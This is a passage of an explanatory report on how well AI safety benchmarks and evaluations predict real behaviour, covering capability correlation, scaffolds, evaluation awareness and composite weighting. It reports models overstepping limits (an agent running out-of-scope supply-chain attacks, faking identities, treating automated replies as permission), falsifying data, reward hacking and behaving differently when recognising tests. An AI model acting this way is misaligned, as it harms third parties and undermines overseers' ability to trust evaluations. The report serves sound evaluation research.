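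The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On the same questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while root mean square calibration error, another common measure, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a model can improve its score without getting better at judging its own uncertainty.

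Later work supports much of this. Ren and colleagues had already found that scores on the BBQ questions with enough information to answer correlated closely with capability (0.77), which fits the later finding about reasoning. Desai and colleagues went further with TruthfulQA, classing it as a knowledge test, following HELM's labels. *When No Benchmark Exists* found a similar split within its scoring scheme. Its score for cooperating with misuse helped separate safer models from versions with their refusals removed, while its score for how realistic a scenario seemed tracked model size, not safety.

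Other results suggest caution about any single correlation, because it can change with the models tested and the scoring method. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agent-safety benchmarks, including R-Judge, which asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Across the first nine models, the share of harmless records correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. With 20 models, the correlation fell to 0.16. When the same answers were scored in a way that also gave credit for spotting unsafe records, the correlation was 0.71.

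A safety test can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A more capable agent may be less likely to misread an instruction and delete the wrong files, which makes the user safer whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues were mainly concerned with research priorities, and argued for concentrating on problems that scaling alone will not solve. A release committee, by contrast, has to decide whether a particular model is safe enough. It can use a score that rises with capability, provided that the score measures a behaviour the committee cares about. It should not treat the rise as evidence that the company has improved its safety methods, or assume that other risks have fallen too. The growth in capability that improves truthfulness also gives a model more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, as the WMDP results show.

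### Many parts, or bad tests?

Safety tests can be well designed even if their results correlate weakly with one another. Desai and colleagues, who do not treat low correlations as proof of bad design, give the example of the Apgar score for newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone, which need not rise and fall together for the total to be useful. "Bias" could likewise cover several real problems that are largely unrelated.

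*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this view. The researchers tested up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and used the 134 with complete results to look for common factors, underlying properties that could explain why some scores move together. A single factor fitted badly and explained 47% of the variation between models, while three factors explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so a developer learns almost nothing about whether a model repeats falsehoods by finding that it refuses harmful requests.

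Some safety tests also agreed very well. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, another refusal test, had a correlation of 0.89, higher than the 0.82 that Ren and colleagues cite for the mathematics sections of the two main American college admissions tests. Desai and colleagues found weaker agreement, but the results are compatible because some pairs of tests in a group can agree closely even when others do not. This evidence gives developers more reason to treat these two tests as substitutes than to treat refusal tests in general that way.

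But the names were still unreliable. Only three of the five benchmarks meant to test whether models refuse harmful requests fell under refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer grouped with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench grouped with a health test under contextual harm. AdvBench and the health test were also the only two of the eight benchmarks that marked answers by searching for set words or phrases, so contextual harm may partly reflect that marking method.

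Two reasonable agent-safety benchmarks can rank the same model very differently. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models on three benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored best on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it came last at recognizing harmless records as safe, getting only 4% of them right. Both results may be correct, because the two benchmarks test different things. But AgentHarm's main score does not distinguish an agent that refuses from one that tries and fails, so a small model may score well partly because it cannot complete the tasks.

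The number of models limits all of these studies. Wang and colleagues first found an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. With seven models, two unrelated rankings will show a correlation of at least 0.79 in either direction about one time in 20 by chance. That threshold is about 0.47 with 18 models and about 0.27 with 53.

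Those figures assume independent models, but companies release several versions built in much the same way, so ten models from one family provide less evidence than ten from different companies. Desai and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole families when they calculated their confidence intervals. Random error also pulls correlations towards zero, so two good tests will seem to disagree if each gives unstable scores.

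A small sample cannot easily explain why BBQ's accuracy score correlates with reasoning ability in both older and newer models, or why a benchmark's gender score agrees with its race score but not with other benchmarks' gender scores. The idea that safety has many parts does not explain these results either, since gender-bias tests should still give similar results. Most plausibly, safety has many parts and some tests also measure the wrong one.

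### Using one score or an average

If safety has many parts, a developer can use a single benchmark only as evidence about the part it measures. A good HarmBench result would support the claim that a model refuses direct requests for harmful help, but not claims about its honesty or how it uses tools. The developer would also need to separate out HarmBench's copyright results before comparing two models. A release rule that required only "a passing safety score" would let the developer pick whichever part its model did well on.

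Averaging benchmark scores makes sense in two situations. When several tests measure the same property with independent errors, averaging them cancels some of the error. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench may come close to meeting these conditions. When the tests measure different properties, the average is an index, like the Apgar score, and someone has to justify which parts it includes and how much each one counts. A developer that gave equal weight to the eight benchmarks in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study would give refusal more influence than truthfulness, simply because researchers have built more refusal tests.

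Averaging mislabeled benchmarks does not correct their labels. If better reasoning raises scores on three bias tests, it will also raise their average, which will look more trustworthy because it rests on more questions. Averaging also helps little when models score about the same on most of the tests. This is true of three of HELM Safety's four refusal tests, so differences between models in that part of the average come mainly from the fourth, HarmBench.

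Some checks are easy enough to run before every release. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that ignored the records and always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's headline measure. That is higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. Any developer can do the same calculation for its own tests. Desai and colleagues have also published their full set of scores, so the designer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles.

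Developers could apply these methods to their private tests, which none of these studies covers. They would need results from many models, but a company that has tested only its own will mostly have closely related models to compare. Even with a wide range of models, two refusal tests could agree almost perfectly and both be misleading, because models may behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested.

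## Do test results predict behaviour after release?

A release decision is partly a forecast that a model will behave similarly in testing and in use, where customers connect it to their own software and ask it for things no tester thought of. Developers could check this forecast by comparing test scores with the models' later behaviour, but they have published few such comparisons. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from researchers who make a test more like real use and see whether the score changes.

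### The software around the model

A typical benchmark puts questions directly to the model. In a product, the model often works inside a scaffold, software that controls what text the model receives, which tools it can use and what happens to its output. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) put the same benchmark questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds, and collected 60,112 scored answers. The questions covered social bias (BBQ), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), sycophancy, and the balance between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones (XSTest and OR-Bench).

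In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, separate calls to the model deal with each part, and a final call combines the results.

| Model | Safe answers when asked directly | Change with ReAct (points) | Change with multi-agent (points) | Change with map-reduce (points) |
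|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (no sycophancy results) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Across all the models, ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. Map-reduce did the most damage on TruthfulQA, where the average score fell from 83.5% to 64.2% and some models lost up to 38 points.

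Gringras also expresses the effect as a "number needed to harm", a measure doctors use for the side effects of treatments. It is the reciprocal of the added failure rate. If a scaffold adds 7 percentage points of failures, the number is 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14, so the scaffold causes roughly one extra failure in every 14 queries. For TruthfulQA alone, the number is 5. Benchmark questions are much more awkward than most customer queries, so a company that uses map-reduce should not expect an extra unsafe answer in every 14 of those.

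Part of the drop occurs because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually leaves the answer options out of the calls that work on parts of a question. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions and five models. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, while Llama 4 recovered nothing. Gringras therefore does not treat the whole drop as a loss of underlying safety.

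Scores differed between question formats even without map-reduce's splitting. Models gave unbiased answers to 94.3% of a sample of BBQ questions in multiple-choice form and 99.2% in open-ended form. On sycophancy, the difference was almost 20 points. Gringras scored multiple-choice answers by matching the chosen option and open-ended answers with an AI judge, so he could not separate the effect of the format from the effect of the scoring. Either way, a developer that tests a chatbot with multiple-choice questions is measuring something slightly different from what its customers will get.

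Gringras used simple scaffolds that he wrote for the study, and he did not test dangerous capabilities. He also used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, to help build the testing software. Excluding Opus from the average reduces the loss from map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6.

Gringras advises testing each configuration separately. Developers can do this for their own products, but many customers build scaffolds that the developer never sees. A single combined score is not a safe substitute. Gringras estimated its reliability at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88, a range that runs from useless to very good.

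### Answering a question and acting on it

Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. One example from TrustLLM, a widely cited benchmark, casts the model as a babysitter choosing between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something lethal. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that answers to such questions reveal little about an agent built from the same model.

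They point out that predicting a model's behaviour after release from its test answers requires two assumptions. The first is that the model's answers predict its behaviour inside a scaffold, and the second is that this behaviour is similar across the situations it will encounter in use. The first assumption requires, among other things, that the model can accurately report what it would do in circumstances it has never been in, and that it tends to do so.

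They compare two versions of one situation to show how much the circumstances differ. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short paragraph saying that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and is then asked whether it will. A real agent would receive a mix of lunch plans, a fire-safety policy, office gossip and an e-mail in which someone mentions tomorrow's upgrade. Nobody would point out that it could copy itself or ask whether it will. The agent could also run code and send messages, while the questionnaire only allows a "yes" or "no".

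Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and say that whether a model's test answers diverge from its behaviour is an open empirical question. Their criticism applies only to tests of what a model tends to do, not to tests of what it can do. A model that correctly answers a difficult chemistry question has shown that it can produce the answer, however it would behave after release.

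The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run a test that comes closer to real action. It placed models in a very difficult simulated cybersecurity exercise. Earlier attempts had failed, and somebody appeared to have left internet access on by accident. AISI then checked whether the models attempted supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will install. It based the scenario on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Other AI models wrote the response to every command, so the models being tested could not reach a real network. The classifiers that normally block hacking were switched off.

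Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

OpenAI's system card for Astra, published earlier in September, reported the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI was still doing follow-up experiments then, which may account for the difference. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly in the instructions, the count fell to 2 in 500. A forecast for real use would therefore depend heavily on how carefully customers word their instructions.

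Astra's written reasoning supports the distinction between how a model answers questions and how it acts. In a subset of runs that were more likely to produce this behaviour, Astra always considered what was in scope, but still often attacked targets outside it. It often requested permission and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated that reply as approval, even after noting that it was probably automated. Astra might well have given the right answer on a questionnaire about whether it should attack a stranger's software without permission.

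AISI's result is also hard to square with OpenAI's own tests, in which Astra stayed within its limits much better than Sol.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by an automated reviewer (OpenAI) | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way past a warning or access barrier (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
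| Completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The last two tests look especially alike because both gave an agent a hacking task it would probably fail and an opportunity to cheat, yet they ranked the two models in opposite orders. This may be because AISI counted completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness, so a less capable model might score better because its attacks fail. Astra may also have learned to leave nearby test equipment alone without learning to do the same with strangers' software. OpenAI warns that its test used only two planted services and offers limited evidence about other tasks. A committee that saw only OpenAI's three results would have expected Astra to do better than Sol in AISI's simulation.

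During 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI also took unauthorised action against real organisations. OpenAI wrote its test involving the off-limits service after one such incident, and AISI based its scenario on things models had already done. Each test can show whether a later model repeats a known failure, but both came too late to predict the original one. According to AISI, how to spot failures that no earlier model has shown is an urgent and open technical question.

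### When the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would after release. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception and sabotage, spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra. In one task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But according to OpenAI's system card, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. The figure was 50.6% when Astra had the most time to reason. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

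Awareness of being tested is less common in tests that resemble ordinary work. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks from inside the company, Astra showed signs of it in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original records of real work. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model had shown such signs, Astra still received 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, up from 53% fewer across all tasks. Astra's better result is therefore not explained by awareness that the models expressed, but it might be explained by awareness they did not express. Astra is also better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

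A model that recognises a test may behave worse, because it decides that nothing is real and acts carelessly. The test then exaggerates the danger. Something like this could explain why Hsu and Arnesen found that models behaved worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. It could also have affected AISI's simulation, because Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in it. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that it is in a simulation, AISI's results are much weaker evidence about what it would do in the real world.

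A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In earlier security incidents, models from other developers stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then went beyond their permitted scope. A developer therefore can't dismiss a bad result just because the model thought it was in a test.

When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it warned prospective investors that models' potential awareness of evaluations "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Wang and Soni's Reuters report on the prospectus. Companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in a prospectus, so the warning alone does not show how serious Anthropic considers the problem. But it is consistent with Apollo's conclusion about a competitor's model.

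When a model reasons during a test about how testers will grade or monitor it, OpenAI suggests treating that test much like one whose questions leaked into the training data. On that view, the committee should give a clean result less weight, though OpenAI does not say how much less.

### From knowledge to real harm

A model can answer biology questions well and know a great deal about laboratory work without being much use to a beginner. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how developers used to treat low scores as an implicit argument for safety, since a model that failed a biology quiz could hardly help to build a weapon. That argument weakened as scores rose. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory instructions, close to the score of about 79% for human experts with internet access.

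*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) directly tested whether such scores translate into help at the laboratory bench. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with only the internet, on tasks that together resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic material. In the group with AI models, 5.2% completed the core steps, compared with 6.6% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

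A null result from a trial of this size does not rule out a meaningful effect, because so few people in either group succeeded. A rough calculation from the two percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from about nine percentage points worse with an AI model to about six points better. A six-point improvement would nearly double the internet group's success rate. When the researchers pooled results from the individual tasks, they estimated that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 (a moderate hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

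The trial is evidence that a model can score high on a biology question set without giving novices substantial practical help. The models could answer hard questions, but their users still had to know what to ask, judge the answers and carry out delicate work by hand. The trial is much weaker evidence that the models were safe. Someone with more training might have gained more from them, and the models of late 2026 are considerably more capable than the ones Hong and colleagues tested.

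A developer that strengthens safeguards because of a high score on a question set may therefore be acting earlier than it needs to. The trial did not test how reassuring a low score is, because its models already did well on the questions.

### Rankings and lower bounds

Defenders of these tests can accept all four gaps and still argue that a test does not need to predict an exact rate of harm. It may be enough for the test to show which of two models is safer, or to set a lower bound on how dangerous a model is.

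The reply has good support on capabilities. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of it in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Rewording the task is unlikely to eliminate a gap that large.

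Rankings of behaviour have been less consistent. Astra and Sol swapped places between OpenAI's tests and AISI's. Gringras's study has no sycophancy results for Gemini, so this comparison leaves it out. Of the other five models, Llama 4 came last when he asked the questions directly and second when he used map-reduce. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice format and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. A developer that wants to claim its new model is safer than the old one should at least check that their order stays the same when the format and scaffold change.

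Success on a test sets a lower bound on a model's capabilities, because a model that has done something can do it. AISI said its Zero Energy results show the models' minimum capabilities, not their limits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A larger budget, better software around the model or a human guide could improve these results.

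But a lower bound on capability does not give a lower bound on risk, because the models' safeguards were off during the Zero Energy test and no security team was watching the network. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. As Help Net Security reports, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. The test gives an even weaker bound on behaviour, because a model that attacks in a simulation might not attack when it believes the target is real.

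A lower bound on harm can justify restrictions, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. But a developer needs an upper bound to justify a release, which means having some reason to think the harm will be no greater than it can accept. Tests in which nothing went wrong provide that reason only if they resemble real use, and the gaps give reason to doubt that they do.

### Comparing forecasts with records from real use

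OpenAI has begun to check some of its forecasts of how new models will behave. In a method it calls deployment simulation, staff replay past conversations, let the new model write the next response, and count how often it misbehaves. After release, they compare that rate with the rate of the same behaviour in real traffic. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the company tried this on four models with about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, one of the four, the researchers fixed their predictions before they could see any usage data.

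*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* examined the kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Difficult prompts are standard in safety benchmarks, so this is some of the most direct evidence that a developer can improve its benchmark score without users seeing any improvement.

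This is still evidence from one company about its own models. If the replay ends with the new model's response, it can't show how users would react, and old conversations don't include uses that only a more capable model makes possible. The simulation also can't measure very rare harms, because they would probably not occur at all in 1.3 million conversations. Researchers outside the company could replay public collections of conversations, but OpenAI cautions that older collections may miss current failures because people now use AI differently.

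To settle how well safety tests predict behaviour, developers would need to do something similar for each important test and many more models. Before a launch, the developer would record the rate its tests imply for each behaviour. Afterwards, it would publish the actual rates for chatbots and for each main kind of scaffold separately, along with the number of conversations or agent tasks measured. People would need to check a random sample of the traffic, including cases the automated monitors had passed, because a monitor that misses the same behaviour before and after release would make the forecast look accurate.

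Even with these records, two things would distort the comparison. First, developers mostly release models that did well enough on their tests, so the records would contain little about models that did badly. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, will never have a public record to compare with its scores. Second, models with alarming results get stronger safeguards. If GPT-6 Astra causes little damage, that could mean that the cyber tests exaggerated the danger or that the safeguards worked. Developers could partly separate these explanations by counting the harmful requests and actions that the safeguards blocked, and by including records from internal use of models they never released.

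Developers cannot wait for enough real biological weapons cases to test their forecasts. The best available substitute is to repeat trials like that of Hong and colleagues with newer models and more participants, and to give the same models the usual question sets. If novices do better in the laboratory as the models' scores rise, the question sets can serve as an early warning. Developers will need a different test if the novices do not improve while the scores approach 100%.

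## How much do the weights change the verdict?

Even if all of a developer's tests predicted real behaviour, the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each result. The weights can change which of two models looks safer, but in some cases every possible weighting gives the same answer, and simple arithmetic is usually enough to tell which case applies.

In symbols, a composite score is:

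S = Σ wᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the model's result on test i, wᵢ is the weight of that test, and the weights add up to 1.

### The flip point

Suppose model A beats model B by d₁ points on test 1, and B beats A by d₂ points on test 2. If test 1 has weight w and test 2 has the rest, A's composite is ahead by:

wd₁ − (1 − w)d₂

This lead falls to zero at the flip point:

w* = d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)

A wins if test 1 has more weight than that, and B wins if it has less.

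FORTRESS, a benchmark from Scale Labs, a research group at the AI company Scale, gives each model two scores, and lower is better on both. The risk score rises when a model helps with harmful requests, for example about weapons or fraud. The over-refusal score rises when the model declines harmless versions of the same requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, got 14.1 for risk and just over 21 for over-refusal. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, got 21.7 and 5.2. Claude leads by 7.6 points on risk and o1 leads by about 16 on over-refusal, so the flip point, the weight on risk at which the two models tie, is 16 / (7.6 + 16), or about 68%. With equal weights, o1 wins with a combined score of about 13 to Claude's 18. With 80% of the weight on risk, Claude wins with about 16 to o1's 18.

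Scale Labs ranks models by risk and reports over-refusal alongside, without combining the two scores. A reader who looks only at the ranking gives risk 100% of the weight.

The same calculation applies to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked in opposite orders on two hacking tests. Astra did 55.4 points better on OpenAI's test, in which agents could attack an off-limits service. Sol did 22.9 points better in AISI's simulation of supply-chain attacks. Astra has the better composite if OpenAI's test gets more than 29% of the weight. In other words, Sol comes out ahead only if one supply-chain attack counts for more than 2.4 times as much as one attack on the off-limits service. Many people would give it that much weight, because a supply-chain attack harms strangers.

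However, if we replace AISI's later figure for Astra with the 12% rate from OpenAI's system card and leave Sol's rate unchanged, the ratio would have to be nearly ten. In this case, uncertainty about one measurement matters as much as most disagreements about weights would.

Weights make no difference when one model is better on everything. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety and security, launched a public record of its results in December 2026. The figures below come from the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The reward hacking row shows how often agents cheated by getting credit for a task without properly doing it.

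| Failure rate (lower is better) | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical misuse safeguards | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological misuse safeguards | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Reward hacking | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The order is the same in every row, so any set of positive weights puts Astra first and Neon last. Committee members who disagree about whether biology matters more than cheating would still get the same ranking.

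That would no longer be guaranteed if the committee added prompt injection. According to iAfrica, Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking in Gray Swan's tests, but Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best against hidden instructions. Moving all the weight from reward hacking to prompt injection would therefore change the choice from Astra to Argon. The weight at which the order flips depends on how far each model trails on the test it does not lead.

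### Stated weights and effective weights

A test on which all models score about the same can hardly affect their order, whatever weight it has. The weight that a publisher assigns can therefore be very different from a test's effective weight, its actual influence on the differences between composite scores. One way to calculate a test's share of that influence is:

wᵢ Cov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

A test's share of the composite's variance is its weight multiplied by the covariance between its results and the composite, divided by that variance. The shares of all the tests add up to 1.

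EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* includes an index that grades models partly on requirements derived from European law. The overall figure matches a plain average of three scores, here called A, B and C. The table applies the formula to the 15 models ranked third to seventeenth.

| Score | Weight in the average | Lowest and highest result | Share of the variation in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | 48 and 60 | About 22% |
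| B | 33% | 68 and 100 | About 70% |
| C | 33% | 62 and 71 | About 9% |

Score B has about eight times as much influence as C, although both have the same weight. Much of this is due to the two lowest-ranked models, which scored 68 and 78 on B. Removing them from the index would reduce B's influence even if the weights stayed the same.

A publisher can even this out by rescaling each test so that results have the same spread. On these figures, GPT-5.4 Mini would fall from third of the 15 to sixth, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would rise from sixth to third. But if models differ by only a point or two on a test, the differences may be mostly chance, and rescaling magnifies them. Rescaling also makes the results depend on which models are in the comparison, so adding a third model could make two others change places.

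The unit of measurement also matters. iAfrica reports Gray Swan's prompt injection results as the share of cases in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts. The rate was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a gap of 92 points. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, those rates would correspond to about 0.2% and 17% per attempt, a gap of 17 points. Reward hacking rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, a gap of 62 points. In an equally weighted average, prompt injection would therefore have a wider spread than reward hacking if the publisher used the 15-attempt rate, but a narrower one if it used the per-attempt rate.

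HELM Safety, Stanford's average of five benchmarks, has both kinds of hidden weight. It weights the benchmarks equally, so each prompt counts for more in a benchmark with fewer prompts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page lists 400 prompts, and its *Anthropic Red Team* page lists 995 for another of the five, so one HarmBench prompt counts for about 2.5 times as much as one from Anthropic Red Team. HarmBench's 100 copyright prompts, which a model can pass without refusing anything, make up 5% of the overall score.

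The effective weights are even more unequal, because nearly every model passes nearly every prompt on three of HELM's refusal tests. A model that improves from 60% to 80% on HarmBench gains four points overall, while one that already scores 93% on one of those three tests can gain at most 1.4 points from it. The Stanford lab marks HarmBench as saturated too, although Stewart and colleagues found enough variation to study when they used their strict scoring.

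### What an average can hide

In the invented example below, model P is excellent on three tests and bad on the fourth, while model Q is fairly good on all four. Higher scores are better.

| Rule | P (99, 98, 97, 40) | Q (80, 80, 80, 80) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 83.5 | 80 | P |
| Harmonic mean | 71.9 | 80 | Q |
| Lowest score | 40 | 80 | Q |
| Veto below 50 | Stopped | Passes | Q |

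An average favours P because its three strong results make up for its weak one. They should not if the fourth test measures whether the model helps people make weapons. Giving that test more weight would also put Q ahead, but the weight would have to rise from 25% to just over 31%, because P leads by an average of 18 points on the other three tests and trails by 40 on this one. A later model with slightly better results on the other tests could offset the extra weight, but a veto based on the fourth test would still stop it.

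The harmonic mean is a compromise between the plain average and the lowest score. It divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals (one divided by each score), so low scores pull it down more than high ones pull it up. HiveTrace uses it to rank harmful-content filters. For each dataset, it takes the harmonic mean of the share of harmful content a filter catches and the share of safe content it lets through. A filter that blocked everything would get 50% from a plain average and zero from a harmonic mean. HiveTrace then combines related datasets in the same way and says that the weakest one defines the group score. This slightly exaggerates the effect, since P's harmonic mean is 71.9 and its weakest score is 40.

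EuroSafeAI's index shows how an average can hide a low score. It rates an overall score of 65 to 79 "Good" and one below 50 "Poor". GPT-5.3 Chat scored 49, 99 and 65, which average 71, so it is "Good" overall despite one score in the "Poor" range. The same is true of three other models in the table. A veto on any score below 50 would block all four, but it would pass Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent, which has the lowest overall score of the 17 models but no score below 50. Which models look worst therefore depends on whether the rule is a veto or an average, and that choice affects the outcome more than a small adjustment to the weights would.

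### Chance results near a threshold

A veto treats a test result as exact. Suppose a developer will not release a model that fails more than 3% of the time, and the model fails 4 of 200 trials, or 2%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true failure rates that fit such a result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.02), n is the number of trials (200), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.8% to 5.0%, so the model may be well within the limit or well over it.

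The developer has to decide whether to pass a model when the result is uncertain. It could accept any observed rate below 3%, which allows up to five failures in 200, or require the whole interval to be below 3%, which allows only one. The table shows how often each rule would pass a model whose true failure rate is acceptable (2%) and one whose rate is not (4%).

| Rule | Chance of passing at a true rate of 2% | Chance of passing at a true rate of 4% |
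|---|---|---|
| Up to five failures in 200 | 79% | 19% |
| At most one failure in 200 | 9% | 0.3% |

The strict rule makes sense if a failure could kill people, but would be wasteful if a failure means a rude reply. Running more trials reduces the conflict between the two rules. If the observed rate stays at 2%, the whole interval is below 3% after about 1,120 trials. Running that many is affordable when an automated system marks the answers, but not when each trial takes a specialist a day.

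False alarms also add up across tests. If an acceptable model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent vetoes, the chance that at least one stops it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 17 vetoes, one for each benchmark in Gray Swan's tracker, it would be 58%. To keep the total at 5% with ten vetoes, the developer would have to reduce the false alarm rate on each test to about 0.5%. It could do that by running more trials or loosening the limits, but looser limits let through a larger number of dangerous models. The problem is smaller when the tests overlap, because the false alarms then tend to fall on the same models.

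Rerunning failed tests to deal with false alarms also gives bad models more chances to pass. A model with a 30% chance of passing a test has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries. Planning a larger second test in advance and counting the results of both tests would be safer.

Sampling error matters less for the large gaps in Gray Swan's results than for the small ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the reward hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A single scenario could explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's cheating rate of 0.8% and Sol's rate of 1.1%. Sol would only have to cheat 7.5 percentage points more often than Astra in that scenario and equally often in the other 24. One scenario could not explain the gap between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated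 in 62.8% of runs.

### What publishers have chosen

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched a safety index on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a composite of five evaluations, including versions of FORTRESS, OR-Bench and a cybersecurity test. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. The company says this is because the harms covered are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use.

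This is a good reason to care about refusals, but over-refusal harms the people who ask harmless questions. Whether refusals deserve extra weight depends on how many of those people there are and what they lose. With the FORTRESS scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, a 60% weight on risk would produce a different winner from a 75% weight. Artificial Analysis prints a weight beside each evaluation in another of its composites, the Decision Index, so readers can calculate the effect of different weights themselves.

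The choice of subjects may matter more than the weight on refusals. The safety index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because so much depends on context. The company plans to add these areas later, but for now their weight is zero, so a model could become much more manipulative without its score falling. This is a sensible way to begin, as long as nobody takes "safety index" to mean that it covers everything that makes a model safe.

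For the index, Artificial Analysis also tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, but it tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without the separate filters that a company might add. It does this to imitate a motivated attacker, who would not add a filter. A company that plans to run an open model behind a good filter would need a different comparison.

Gray Swan publishes each result separately, so it does not impose its own weights on readers. It also keeps the test questions private. The company says it funds its own public evaluations and keeps full control of the findings, but it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also tests (Gray Swan, 2026).

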